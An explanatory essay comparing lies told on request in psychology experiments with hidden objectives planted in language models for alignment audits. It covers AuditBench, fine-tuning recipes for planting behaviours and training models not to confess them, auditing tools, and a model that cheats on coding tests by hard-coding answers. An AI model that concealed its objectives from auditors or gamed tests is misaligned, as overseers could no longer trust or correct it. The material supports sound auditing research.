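# Sanctioned Laboratory Lies and Planted Model Objectives as Test Cases: Which Way Is Each Biased?

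## What are sanctioned lies and planted objectives, and why do researchers use them?

Lie detection research measures how well people or instruments can tell a lie from a sincere statement. Alignment auditing, a much younger field, examines AI models for goals and habits that their developers did not intend or do not know about. Both fields need cases to test their methods on, and researchers mostly create these themselves. Psychologists ask volunteers to lie. AI researchers train a model to behave in some unwanted or merely odd way, then test whether someone who hasn't been told what the behavior is can identify it. Critics in both fields complain that these cases differ from real ones. If they are right, the tests could make detection look either easier or harder than it is.

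In *All mouth and trousers?* (2023), Mann, Vrij and colleagues studied sanctioned lies that people told about their opinions. They recruited 110 participants, about half of them students at the researchers' university. The participants read four short stories about somebody who had suffered an injustice, over university fees or the cost of living, for example, and picked the most unfair. They then answered 48 questions about which protest actions would be appropriate, ranging from displaying a poster to physical violence. After they had answered, an experimenter told half of them to be honest in the coming interview and the other half to claim that they would condone much less than they really did. The interviews took place on Zoom, and the researchers recorded them. Everyone received £10. Participants also believed that they would enter a draw for £50 of shopping vouchers if they convinced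 the interviewer, and would have to write a statement of their real beliefs if they failed.

A student in the lying half therefore knew that the experimenter wanted the lie, could take as long as she liked to prepare it, and stood to lose very little. Many of the lies were also small, because 25 of the 55 liars had condoned nothing beyond the mildest level of protest on the questionnaire, which left them hardly anything lower to claim.

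The AI version replaces the student with a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly released language model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours. One behaviour, "Secret Loyalty", is a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the copies not to admit their behaviours and had a second AI model, running as an autonomous agent, audit them. They told the agent that there was a hidden behaviour but not what it was. The agent questioned each target until the agent itself had generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

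### The missing answer sheet

Both teams gain ground truth by this, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie or what objective a model has. Ground truth is usually missing in a natural case, where someone chose to tell a lie or a model acquired an objective in training without anyone intending it. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that he supports a strike, and one of them suspects that he does not. They have nothing they can check to find out who is right. A developer who suspects a model of slanting its answers on some topic has much the same problem, and can only look at more of the model's answers. In a made case, which researchers produce on purpose to test detection, they have the answer before the test begins. Mann and colleagues had it in the questionnaires, and Sheshadri and colleagues had it in the training data.

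Researchers also use sanctioned lies and planted objectives because they can control the material. *Transcranial Current Stimulation of the Temporoparietal Junction Improves Lie Detection* (Sowden, Wright and colleagues, 2015) included a video test with 80 clips, in which 20 speakers gave true or false opinions on subjects such as euthanasia and animal testing. Each of the 20 topics had two true clips and two false ones, and two clips for and two against, so judges could not do better by guessing which side people usually take. Such material can also be reused. The *Miami University Deception Detection Database*, which Lloyd, Deska and colleagues released in 2017, holds 320 videos of 80 people talking honestly and dishonestly about their social relationships, and any laboratory can use it. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise released their models, partly because a human auditing team cannot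 repeat an exercise once its members know the answer.

Lies that nobody asked for are harder to collect. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, point out that participants who may choose when to lie do so less often, which leaves fewer lies to analyse. They may also lie only about things they feel confident about or care little about, so that the lies differ from the truths in other ways besides being false. The lie-detection task in *Can you spot a liar?* got around the problem by using interviews with people from an earlier experiment, in which the experimenter had deliberately left them alone with the answers so that they had a chance to cheat. Each had worked with a partner who was secretly a confederate of the researchers, so the researchers knew who had cheated and which denials were lies that participants had chosen to tell.

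Creating a case doesn't completely settle its ground truth either. When Mann and colleagues asked participants afterwards how truthful they had been, the liars' average answer was 30%, so a transcript labelled "lie" may contain a good deal of sincere opinion. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since Llama already had quirks of its own before they planted any. An agent that reports one of those original quirks may have found something true about the model but gets no credit for it.

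### What "laboratory lie" runs together

Wright and colleagues list five standard complaints about laboratory studies of lying: experimenters tell participants to lie, experimenters sanction the lies, participants have little motivation to succeed, they have little to fear from failing, and liar and judge hardly interact. The first four concern assignment, permission and stakes. These usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

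A sanctioned lie is one that the experimenter instructed or allowed, and an unsanctioned lie is one the speaker chose to tell without permission. Permission arguably matters because it removes the wrongdoing, and with it the guilt and anxiety that might show. Stakes are what the speaker gains by being believed and loses by being disbelieved. Assignment is whether the experimenter or the speaker decides that the speaker will lie on a given occasion.

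Each of these features can vary independently. Wright and colleagues ran a game in which players in groups of five or six took turns arguing for a true or a false opinion, as assigned by a card, for about 20 seconds. The other players judged whether each opinion was the truth or a lie. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50. The experimenter assigned and permitted every lie, but the stakes were higher than usual, and the listeners had not given permission to be lied to and could lose by believing a false statement. Other experimenters have let players choose when to lie, so the lies are permitted but not assigned.

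Not all laboratory lies have low stakes. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the research on unaided lie detection up to 2005, and in about 40% of their samples the speakers had some special motivation to succeed. Outside the laboratory, many lies do have low stakes. Wright and colleagues cite diary-style research in which most everyday lies were unplanned and of little consequence if discovered, and they add that a job or family role can oblige people to lie when they would prefer not to. Unsanctioned, low-stakes lies are perhaps the most common kind. A criminal suspect's false denial is also a real lie, but a very different one, so critics who call laboratory lies "unlike real lies" need to specify which real lies they mean.

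### What "planted objective" runs together

A planted objective is a goal, preference or behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model for others to find. The trained model is called a model organism, a term biologists use for the fruit flies and mice on which they study processes common to many species. The term implies that findings from the trained model will likewise apply to other models. This assumes, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) write in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, that the trained models sufficiently resemble the ones companies deploy.

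Here too, three things tend to occur together, the first of which is timing. Developers build a chat model in stages. They pretrain it at length on general text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Most researchers plant their objective after both stages, in a separate step known as post-hoc fine-tuning. The alternative, integrated training, mixes the examples that teach the objective into the ordinary post-training data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, could do this because they worked with OLMo2-1B, a small model whose entire training data and procedure are public. They reran one stage of its post-training with part of the data altered, trying to reproduce what the data would have looked like if it had favoured the planted behaviour from the start.

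The data in a separate training step is also usually narrow, with every example related to the one behaviour. But researchers can mix in unrelated material, as Szablewski and colleagues did at a ratio of one to one, and still train the model in a separate step.

Researchers also choose the target itself, and they tend to choose things that fit into a sentence, since a grader has to recognise a correct guess. Szablewski and colleagues used a liking for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations, and a set of false beliefs about baking cakes. An objective that nobody chose might not be so easy to describe. Some researchers have moved closer to plausible accidents. Wang and colleagues planted demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as a readiness to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, because a medical model could absorb such a bias from its data. Training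 can also produce behaviour that goes beyond the examples. One set of examples used to train the models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) contained only risky financial advice, yet it produced misbehaviour well beyond finance. Still, integration and dilution deal only with the timing and the data, so the planted objective is still one that somebody picked.

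### How researchers plant an objective

Most methods use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make a given target text more probable. In the most direct version, the target texts are example conversations. To plant the food preference, a researcher would collect questions about what to cook and pair them with answers that favour Italian dishes. Another model, instructed to act as if it had the preference, often writes the answers, so the method is called transcript distillation. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations that displayed it and 3,000 ordinary ones, which kept the model normal on most subjects.

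Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour instead of examples of an assistant answering a user. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per behaviour about fictional evaluations in which testers saw a model called PRISM-4 behave that way. The model being trained reads these as plain text, and when a later prompt identifies it as PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe. Szablewski and colleagues worked the intended quirks into invented news articles, advertisements and résumés.

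The third recipe is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For the food preference, the chosen answer would suggest a risotto and the rejected one a curry. Developers use DPO in ordinary post-training, and Szablewski and colleagues inserted their altered data into the DPO stage. For the Italian food model, they rewrote existing answers in place.

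AuditBench required an extra step because its models, once trained, often described the hidden behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues collected prompts that had led to these confessions, had another model rewrite the replies to remove the revealing parts, and trained on the results in two ways. They also used two methods to plant each of the fourteen behaviours, which produced 56 models in total. Volunteers in a lie study need no equivalent training, because the experimenter asks them to conceal something. In a model organism, researchers install the behaviour and its concealment separately and decide how much of each to include.

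### What the auditor can see

An auditor is any person, team or AI agent that examines a model to find out what it is pursuing. Black-box auditing uses only the model's input and output text. This is mostly conversation, but Sheshadri and colleagues also include techniques that can't be used when interviewing a person, such as writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue, or making it write the user's next message instead of its own.

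White-box auditing adds access to activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. One tool, the logit lens, converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the words the model would favour if the computation stopped there. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into components that often correspond to recognisable topics. An activation oracle is a second model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Auditors can also steer the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it writes and observing what changes. In model diffing, they compare the model's activations with those of the same model before it was changed. A post-hoc organism suits model diffing well because the planting is the only difference between the two copies.

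People usually compare these audits with black-box studies of humans. Bond and DePaulo included only judges who listened to or watched a stranger in real time, without polygraphs, brain scans or any other systematic aid.

### The 54% baseline

Bond and DePaulo's synthesis covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, one from each of 16 speakers, and each statement lasted a little under a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% correct. Average accuracy across 292 samples was 53.98%. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread comes from small samples. They estimate that the true standard deviation between studies is about 4.5 percentage points.

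The judges correctly classified 61.34% of the true statements and 47.55% of the false ones. Their accuracy on lies fell below 50% partly because they tended to believe people, calling about 57% of all statements true. Someone who called 57% of statements true without listening would get 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies right. The judges did between four and five percentage points better on each, and only that margin reflects an ability to tell truths from lies.

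Signal detection theory separates that skill from the readiness to believe. The measure of skill is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of lies that a judge calls lies, F is the share of truths that the judge calls lies, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Zero means no discrimination at all. Putting in the average rates from Bond and DePaulo (H = 0.476, F = 0.387) gives a d′ of roughly 0.23. The players in the card game that Wright and colleagues ran averaged 0.24, with 54.1% correct overall. Their errors ran the other way, however: they caught 57% of the lies and recognised only 51% of the truths, perhaps because people who sit down to a lying game expect lies. The overall figure seems to travel better than its breakdown.

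A score of 54% could mean that lies leave little evidence, or that they leave plenty and people misread it. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, tried to separate these explanations by gathering 144 samples in which researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from several features of behaviour at once. The formulas were right nearly 70% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because researchers usually fit them to statements whose truth they already know, and jurors don't have that help. Even so, a gap of about 15 points suggests that the statements contain more evidence than people use.

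Sheshadri and colleagues found the same gap in their AI auditors, which could turn up evidence without forming a hypothesis from it. One of their models had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found components related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

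### Which way a bias can run

Detectability is how well a given method separates lies from truths, or identifies a hidden objective. The direction of bias compares it across the two kinds of case:

direction of bias = detectability in made cases − detectability in natural cases.

The bias is positive when artificial cases make detection look too easy and negative when they make it look too hard. If a method found 80% of planted objectives and 50% of natural ones, the bias would be +30 points. The bias depends on the detection method as well as the cases. For instance, fear of punishment might add signs of lying that a formula would detect but an untrained observer would miss. Laboratory lies would lack those signs, so they would bias the formula's score but not the observer's.

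Critics of laboratory lies mostly allege a negative bias. Hartwig and Bond quote researchers who hold that lies become easier to detect as studies approach real conditions, because liars with something to lose give themselves away. Critics usually suspect planted objectives of a positive bias. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that naturally acquired behaviour would not. Neither direction is certain, and Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that crude training damages a model in ways that make its planted behaviour harder for some tools to read.

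The two biases can be compared in direction but not in size. A human judge who chooses between "truth" and "lie" is right half the time by chance, while an agent with ten guesses at an open question has no comparable baseline, so a difference of ten points would mean different things in the two settings.

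## Does permission to lie change how easily the lie is caught?

Critics of laboratory research think a volunteer who lies because an experimenter asked her to is harder to catch than someone who lies on his own account. She has done nothing wrong, so she has no reason to feel guilty and no punishment to fear. She should therefore be calmer and find it easier to think while she talks. If guilt, fear and mental strain produce the signs that give liars away, a sanctioned lie will carry fewer of them. Wright and colleagues, who reject the argument, note that critics also use it to explain why judges in experiments do so badly. If the critics are right, the bias is negative, meaning that experiments underestimate how easily unsanctioned lies are caught. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) listed this among the objections to laboratory studies, because lying at an experimenter's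 request may differ in kind from lying without permission.

For the argument to work, permission has to make liars calmer, calmer liars have to behave differently, and judges have to be able to use the difference. Some of the strain of lying may not depend on permission. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants could comply with or defy a request to reveal embarrassing secrets. When they lied, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps suppress unwanted responses became more active, even though they had chosen to lie. Other researchers have found extra activity in similar regions when people tell ordinary laboratory lies. So permission may remove the guilt, but the liar still has to hold back the truth.

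### Tempting people instead of instructing them

To test the argument, researchers need unsanctioned lies that they can prove are lies. They can't tell people to lie, because that would give permission, so they have to set up an opportunity to lie and wait. *To Catch a Liar* (National Communication Association, 2009) describes the best-known setup, a trivia game from Tim Levine's laboratory at Michigan State University.

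Participants arrive for what they believe is a study of teamwork. Each plays a game of ten questions with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The experimenter puts a stack of banknotes in front of each player and takes one away whenever they miss a question. The questions are hard (one is who discovered X-rays), so most pairs miss most of them. Partway through, the experimenter gets a phone call about an emergency and leaves the room, with the answers in a folder within easy reach. The partner suggests looking at them, but drops the idea if the participant is unwilling. After several minutes the experimenter returns and the game continues. An interviewer then questions the two players separately, on camera, and usually asks whether they cheated.

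The partner knows what happened, so the researchers have ground truth without having asked anyone to lie. Participants can refuse to cheat, and those who cheat can admit it. The researchers do deceive participants about the study's purpose and the partner, which research ethics codes generally allow only if the researchers explain the deception afterwards. Until then, a participant who has cheated may well expect serious trouble if anyone finds out, because the research is federally funded and takes place at her own university.

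Experimenters compare these lies with sanctioned ones by adding a condition in which they tell the participant they know she cheated and ask her to deny it to the interviewer. She then tells much the same lie about the same act, but with permission.

### Liars with and without permission

Feeley (1996), in *Exploring sanctioned and unsanctioned lies in interpersonal deception*, compared people who told the truth, a sanctioned lie or an unsanctioned lie in an interview. The groups did not differ in self-reported nervousness, involvement or effort to manage the impression they made. The interviewers noticed no differences in behaviour either. Feeley took this as support for experiments that use sanctioned lies.

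The interviewees' answers are more informative than the interviewers' impressions. If lying without permission made people more anxious, the unsanctioned liars should have reported more nervousness, and they didn't. But self-reports are imprecise, and someone who has just lied about cheating may not be candid about her nerves. The interviewers saw no difference between liars and truth-tellers, so they would not have noticed if one sort of lie showed more signs than the other. Wright and colleagues add that Feeley found no difference in how accurately people judged the two sorts of lie.

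In *The behavioral correlates of sanctioned and unsanctioned deceptive communication*, Feeley and deTurck (1998) found that sanctioned and unsanctioned liars behaved differently. They randomly assigned 93 students to three conditions. In the truthful condition, students described how they had tried to unscramble a set of anagrams. In the other two, a confederate drew the student into cheating by looking at the answers. The experimenter then asked some of these students, the sanctioned liars, to hide the cheating and lie about their "high score", and gave the rest no instructions about what to say. Four student coders analysed the videotapes. The unsanctioned liars made fewer speech errors, hesitated less, looked at the interviewer less and referred less to other people.

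People who lied without permission made fewer errors and hesitated less, whereas the critics predict that they would stumble more. Wright and colleagues read the result as showing that sanctioned lies come with more behavioural cues, and say that they have replicated it in their own laboratory. The finding about gaze is harder to fit with this reading. An observer might have found the unsanctioned liars' gaze more suspicious, because many people believe that liars look away. That belief seems to be wrong. Sporer and Schwandt (2007), in *Moderators of nonverbal indicators of deception*, pooled earlier research and found no evidence that people avoid eye contact when they lie.

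These behaviours are also hard to translate into detectability because Feeley and deTurck's four differences are between two groups of liars, whereas a judge has to tell liars from people telling the truth. A liar who hesitates less than other liars may still hesitate more than honest speakers, or she may be so fluent that she stands out from them too. The groups were also small, about 31 students each if the split was even. With groups of that size, researchers will usually miss differences of less than about 0.5 standard deviations, so there may have been others they did not find.

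According to Wright and colleagues, Sporer and Schwandt pooled 11 studies on permission, which helps with small samples, and found that smiling was the only cue that changed, with people smiling more when nobody had sanctioned the lie. Sporer and Schwandt themselves list sanctioning with motivation, preparation and other conditions that altered many of the relationships between lying and behaviour. Both descriptions can be true, because most of the variation may come from the other conditions. Even the smiling doesn't clearly support the critics, because a frightened liar might smile to cover her fear, but so might a liar who had chosen to lie because she felt confident.

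A larger experiment, reported in Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues' *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment* (2013), tested whether interviewers could catch the lies. Its 243 participants played the trivia game with a confederate who encouraged cheating. A research assistant "caught" some of the cheats and asked them to lie about it, which made their lies sanctioned. The other cheats got no such request and decided for themselves what to say. Four professional polygraph examiners then interviewed the participants, some in person and some by video call. They correctly identified 61.1% of the unsanctioned liars, 55.9% of the sanctioned liars and 59.8% of the truth-tellers. These differences were not statistically significant.

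Taken at face value, the gap between the two groups of liars is a bias of about −5 points in the share of lies caught, the direction the critics expect. But with about 80 people in each group, the margin of error is some 15 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between −20 and +10. This is enough to reject the idea that interviewers would catch nine in ten unsanctioned lies and that permission lowers that rate to near chance, but not to rule out a shift of five or ten points in either direction. Even five points would matter a good deal, because the judges in Bond and DePaulo's synthesis beat guessing by no more than that.

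### Confessions

Permission made a bigger difference to whether people kept lying. Dunbar and Jensen's interviewers got confessions from 58% of the sanctioned liars and 79% of the unsanctioned ones, a gap that is unlikely to be chance in groups of this size. More unsanctioned liars confessed than the interviewers correctly identified, so the accuracy score can't have counted every confession as a catch. If an interviewer's job is to get the truth by whatever means, sanctioned lies make that job look harder than it is.

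Guilt may not explain the gap, because permission wasn't the only thing that varied. To confess, a participant whom the research assistant had asked to lie would have had to break an agreement, and many people don't like to let an experimenter down. She also knew that someone had already discovered her cheating and had not punished it. *Is Interactional Dissynchrony a Clue to Deception?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), which analysed the recordings, reports that participants heard during the interview that they had broken the university's honour code, and knew they could face disciplinary action. That threat must have seemed less credible to people whom a member of the research team had already caught. The comparison therefore changes permission, instruction and stakes together, as does Feeley and deTurck's.

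How the interviewer asks seems to matter at least as much as whether the lie had permission. In Levine's laboratory, where the lies were unsanctioned, about a third of the cheats confessed, depending on the questions. Federal agents did far better in a similar study, also of unsanctioned lies, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. They interviewed 89 students for 3 to 18 minutes each and obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, with no false confessions.

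The same holds for people who only watch the tapes. When Levine's interviewers followed up the question about cheating with "Why should I believe you?", observers were right 50% of the time or less, apparently because the question unsettled honest people. When the interviewers asked what the partner was going to say, which only honest players knew, observers were right 70% of the time. In another study with strategic questions, also described in The Psychologist, 136 students picked out the cheats with 92.7% accuracy. If the absence of permission were enough to give liars away, observers should have done better than chance even when the interviewers asked "Why should I believe you?"

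### Who is left to lie

When people can choose whether to lie, the liars are no longer a random sample. Burgoon points out that perhaps only skilled liars, or people who happen to look honest, will choose to lie. In the trivia game, liars select themselves twice, first by agreeing to cheat and then by denying it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people have cheated. Half are transparent, and an interviewer catches 80% of their lies. The other half are smooth, and she catches 40%. If an experimenter tells everyone to lie, the interviewer catches 60% of the lies overall. If nobody gives instructions, perhaps 40 of the transparent cheats confess at once, but only 10 of the smooth ones do. That leaves 10 transparent liars and 40 smooth ones, and she catches 24 of the 50, or 48%. Detection has fallen by 12 points although nobody has become better at lying.

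Random assignment doesn't fully solve this. Feeley and deTurck could randomly choose which students had permission to lie, but they couldn't make the others lie without it. In Dunbar and Jensen's experiment, about a fifth of the unsanctioned liars kept up the lie to the end, compared with about two-fifths of the sanctioned ones. The unsanctioned liars who lasted were probably tougher than the sanctioned ones who did.

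Coders watched recordings of the interviews, excluding those of people who had confessed, and rated how closely interviewer and participant matched each other's movements and timing on a scale from 1 to 7. In face-to-face interviews, once the interviewer began making accusations, pairs with an unsanctioned liar scored about a point higher than pairs with a sanctioned liar or a truth-teller. Over video calls, the groups did not differ. The unsanctioned liars who had not confessed seem to have interacted more smoothly under pressure than honest people did. Perhaps only smooth people had held out, or perhaps people with something to lose tried harder. The coders had only 74 such interviews across all the conditions, so the pattern may not be reliable.

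Yu and colleagues used software to track nods, head shakes and smiles in 242 of the recordings. Their program distinguished sanctioned from unsanctioned cheats fairly well, but they tested it on only about 15 people per group in each medium, and they decline to say which kind of cheat is easier to detect. When they left out the people who confessed, the share of truth-tellers whom the program classified correctly rose from 67% to 81% in the video calls and from 69% to 88% in person. They suggest that people relax after confessing and begin to behave like truth-tellers. Researchers often treat confessions as anomalies and ignore them, as Dunbar, Bernhold and colleagues note in *The Anatomy of a Confession*. How researchers handle confessions can evidently change how detectable lies appear by more than permission does.

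Whether self-selection is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. To isolate the effect of permission, a researcher has to remove self-selection, because it mixes differences between people with differences between situations. But people who tell natural lies also select themselves, since those who doubt they can lie convincingly will often keep quiet or confess. A laboratory that makes everybody lie therefore includes bad liars who would otherwise have told the truth, and this makes detection look too easy, a positive bias. Any loss of guilt and fear would make detection look too hard. The small differences that researchers have found between sanctioned and unsanctioned lies could mean that both effects are weak or that they roughly cancel. To find out, an experimenter could first measure how convincingly each participant lies under instruction, then tempt her to lie without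 it.

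## Do higher stakes make lies easier to catch?

In the cheating experiments, students who lied without permission also had more to lose than students whom a researcher had asked to lie, so the stakes could have caused any difference between the two groups. Critics of laboratory research object to its low stakes as well as to the permission to lie. A volunteer who isn't believed might miss out on a prize draw, but a suspect might go to prison. If fear of prison makes a lie easier to see, low-stakes experiments make detection look too hard, which is a negative bias.

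### What pressure might do to a speaker

Hartwig and Bond call the critics' theory the leakage hypothesis and trace it to Charles Darwin, who believed that strong emotions are hard to hold back. The psychologists Mark Frank and Paul Ekman updated it in 1997, arguing that liars with a lot at stake feel guilt, disgust or fear of being caught, and that some of that feeling shows in their faces or voices even though they are trying to hide it. Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke, who study lies told in criminal cases, add that a lie with serious consequences is complicated to invent and keep up.

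Bella DePaulo's motivational impairment hypothesis emphasises effort more than emotion. It holds that people who badly want to be believed try too hard and perform worse. But Bond and DePaulo say motivated liars shouldn't be any easier to catch from a transcript alone. Presumably people control their words better than their faces and voices. This fits a 1983 experiment by DePaulo and two colleagues, in which observers caught motivated liars more often than unmotivated ones when they could observe nonverbal behaviour, and less often when they had only the words. Ten Brinke similarly suggests in UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* that highly motivated liars may try so hard that they give off more signs of lying.

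Both theories focus on the liar, but Aldert Vrij, another psychologist who studies police interviews, has pointed out that honest people feel pressure too. An innocent man questioned about a murder faces the same sentence as a guilty one if detectives don't believe him. His fear may produce the same signs as a liar's, and these may hide any difference between lying and telling the truth. Hartwig and Bond call this the context overshadowing hypothesis.

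Some invented numbers show how the predictions differ. Suppose that in a low-stakes interview honest speakers show an average of four nervous signs a minute and liars five, with a standard deviation of four in each group. The gap is a quarter of a standard deviation, and a judge who calls anyone above the midpoint of 4.5 signs a liar gets about 55% right. If higher stakes make only the liars more nervous, raising their average to seven signs, the gap grows to three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a judge who moves his cutoff to the new midpoint gets about 65% right. If higher stakes instead add two signs to both averages, the gap and the best possible score stay the same. But a judge who keeps his old cutoff would now catch 73% of the liars instead of 55%, and would wrongly accuse 65% of the honest speakers instead of 45%.

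The share of lies caught can rise even if lies have not become easier to tell from truths. To find out whether they have, a researcher also has to look at how honest speakers were judged.

### Raising the stakes in an experiment

Bond and DePaulo took 42 comparisons from 20 studies in which experimenters varied how much speakers wanted to be believed. On average, judges told lies from truths better when the speakers were motivated (d = 0.171, 95% CI 0.124 to 0.218).

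For each study, Bond and DePaulo took the share of truths that judges called true, subtracted the share of lies that judges called true, and usually divided the result by a standard deviation across judges to get d. The signal detection measure d′ instead compares the gap between lies and truths with how much individual statements vary. Each judge's share is an average over several statements, which evens out some of the luck, so judges vary less than statements do and the same gap produces a larger d. As a result, accuracy only four percentage points above guessing gives a d of about 0.40, which is larger than some 60% of the effects that social psychologists study.

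The same figures allow a rough conversion from d to accuracy. If a d of 0.40 corresponds to four percentage points, 0.171 corresponds to about 1.7 points, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.2. A second method gives a similar result. The typical judge rated 16 statements, and the scores of people who guess on 16 statements have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Multiplying that by 0.171 gives 2.1 points. Mistaking 0.171 for a d′ and adding it to the usual baseline would give a gain of more than three points, about twice as much.

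The experiments support the critics on the direction of the effect, but the effect is small. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the 42 comparisons come from only 20 studies and some of them must share speakers or judges. The experiments also don't show what happens when a speaker is really afraid. Experimenters can offer money or praise, but they can't threaten a volunteer with prison, and Bond and DePaulo warn that studies of this kind cover a limited range of conditions.

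### Comparing whole studies

To include stronger motives, Bond and DePaulo also compared studies whose speakers had a special reason to succeed with studies whose speakers had none. The motivated group included suspects police had interviewed about serious crimes. The studies also differed in other ways, so they repeated the comparison after adjusting for the medium, preparation time and several other features.

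| | No special motivation | Special motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 53.4% | 53.9% |
| Correct judgments, adjusted | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Statements that judges called true | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| Statements that judges called true, adjusted | 57.2% | 55.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The unadjusted difference was half a point, with a margin of error of about one point either way, judging by the reported test statistic, so a gain of more than about a point and a half is unlikely. That limit is close to the 1.7 points in the experiments, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. On the standardised measure, which also covers studies that used rating scales, judges did slightly worse with motivated speakers (0.40 against 0.46), but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment.

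Motivated speakers did look more dishonest, whether or not they were lying. If lies and truths were equally common, the unadjusted averages in the table imply that judges caught about 46% of unmotivated liars and 50% of motivated ones, but believed about 61% of honest speakers with no special motive and only 57% of those with one. Judges were more suspicious of motivated speakers in general, as one would expect from Vrij's account, so counting only the liars would wrongly suggest that motivation had given them away. The adjusted figures suggest, though, that less than half of the shift was due to motivation itself.

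Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a stereotype of liars. People in many countries picture a liar as someone who is ashamed, fidgets and avoids eye contact, and anyone who is afraid of not being believed may start to look like that. The stereotype is mostly visual, and the effect appeared when judges had only silent video: they called 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful, compared with 47% of motivated ones. When judges had only sound, motivation made no significant difference.

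### Giving the evidence to a formula

None of this rules out leakage, because a frightened liar might give himself away through a combination of small signs that judges would miss without timing and coding his behavior. Hartwig and Bond's collection of statistical formulas, drawn from 144 samples of speakers, is a better test of this possibility.

Hartwig and Bond measured success by the multiple correlation R, which describes how closely a formula's predictions match the truth. R is 0 when the features carry no information and 1 when they separate lies from truths perfectly. It averaged 0.54 in the 86 samples with no special motivation, 0.48 in the 41 with moderate motivation and 0.55 in the 16 with high motivation. These differences were not significant, and neither was the difference between lies that involved strong emotion (0.55) and lies that didn't (0.51). Hartwig and Bond conclude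 that their results do not support leakage.

The figure of about 68% accuracy that people often take from this work needs some explanation. A formula always fits the statements its makers used better than it would fit new ones, since it also picks up accidents in the data. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the overall R of 0.52 would shrink to 0.42 on new statements. They then converted it:

d = 2R / √(1 − R²), share correct = Φ(d/2),

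where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below x. An R of 0.42 gives a d of 0.93 and 68% correct. This d does use the variation between statements, so it isn't comparable with the 0.40 for human judges. Hartwig and Bond also calculated the shrinkage instead of trying the formulas on new statements, and they did so only for the overall average. The 68% is an estimate of how an equation would perform on more statements of the kind that its makers had already collected.

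Accuracy sometimes falls much more on new cases. UBC Magazine reports that ten Brinke had found a combination of facial and verbal signs that classified high-stakes appeals with 90% accuracy, but it didn't hold up when she tried it on new appeals.

### What the high-stakes samples contain

Hartwig and Bond's null result depends on very few samples, and the 16 with high motivation are an odd mixture. One consists of six statements by a convicted murderer and has an R of 0.93. That figure means almost nothing, because with only six statements, even three features unrelated to lying would typically produce an R of around 0.77. Another consists of 202 company financial statements and has an R of 0.32. Fraud may well affect the wording of financial statements, but they have no face or voice that could reveal fear.

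Seven of the 16 samples came from lies that people didn't tell face to face. Across all 144 samples, nearly half of the features researchers coded were about what people said, a fifth were visible behaviour and only a tenth were vocal. Frank and Ekman's theory is mainly about faces and voices, so this is an indirect test of it. Hartwig and Bond found that the mix of features made no significant difference to how well the formulas worked, but a strong effect on faces could still disappear in an average that includes corporate accounts.

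The estimated gain in accuracy from no motivation to high motivation is less than one percentage point. Based on the listed sample sizes and the normal variation between samples, the margin of error is roughly six points either way. High stakes could therefore make lies five points easier or harder for a formula to catch, and the result would probably still have been "not significant", though a gain of 15 or 20 points would have been hard to miss.

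A larger problem is that the highly motivated liars differed from the rest in almost every other way. All of them lied spontaneously in a natural setting, usually during a criminal investigation, whereas an experimenter had arranged most of the unmotivated lies. The paper's list also marks every highly motivated sample as involving strong emotion, and these make up 16 of the 28 emotional samples, so the comparison by emotion largely repeats the comparison by motivation.

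These differences could hide an effect of stakes, because people who choose to lie may be better liars. Suppose that fear makes lies six points easier to catch and self-selection makes them six points harder. The two effects would cancel, giving the same result that Hartwig and Bond found. Mistakes about who was lying would also lower the measured accuracy for high-stakes lies, and these mistakes are more likely when nobody arranged the lie.

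These samples can't isolate the effect of stakes, but that matters less for judging whether laboratory results carry over to police interviews. Real suspects are afraid, have chosen to lie and are sitting in a police station, so the comparison needs to include all these conditions together. The similar values of R are reassuring on that question, at least for formulas.

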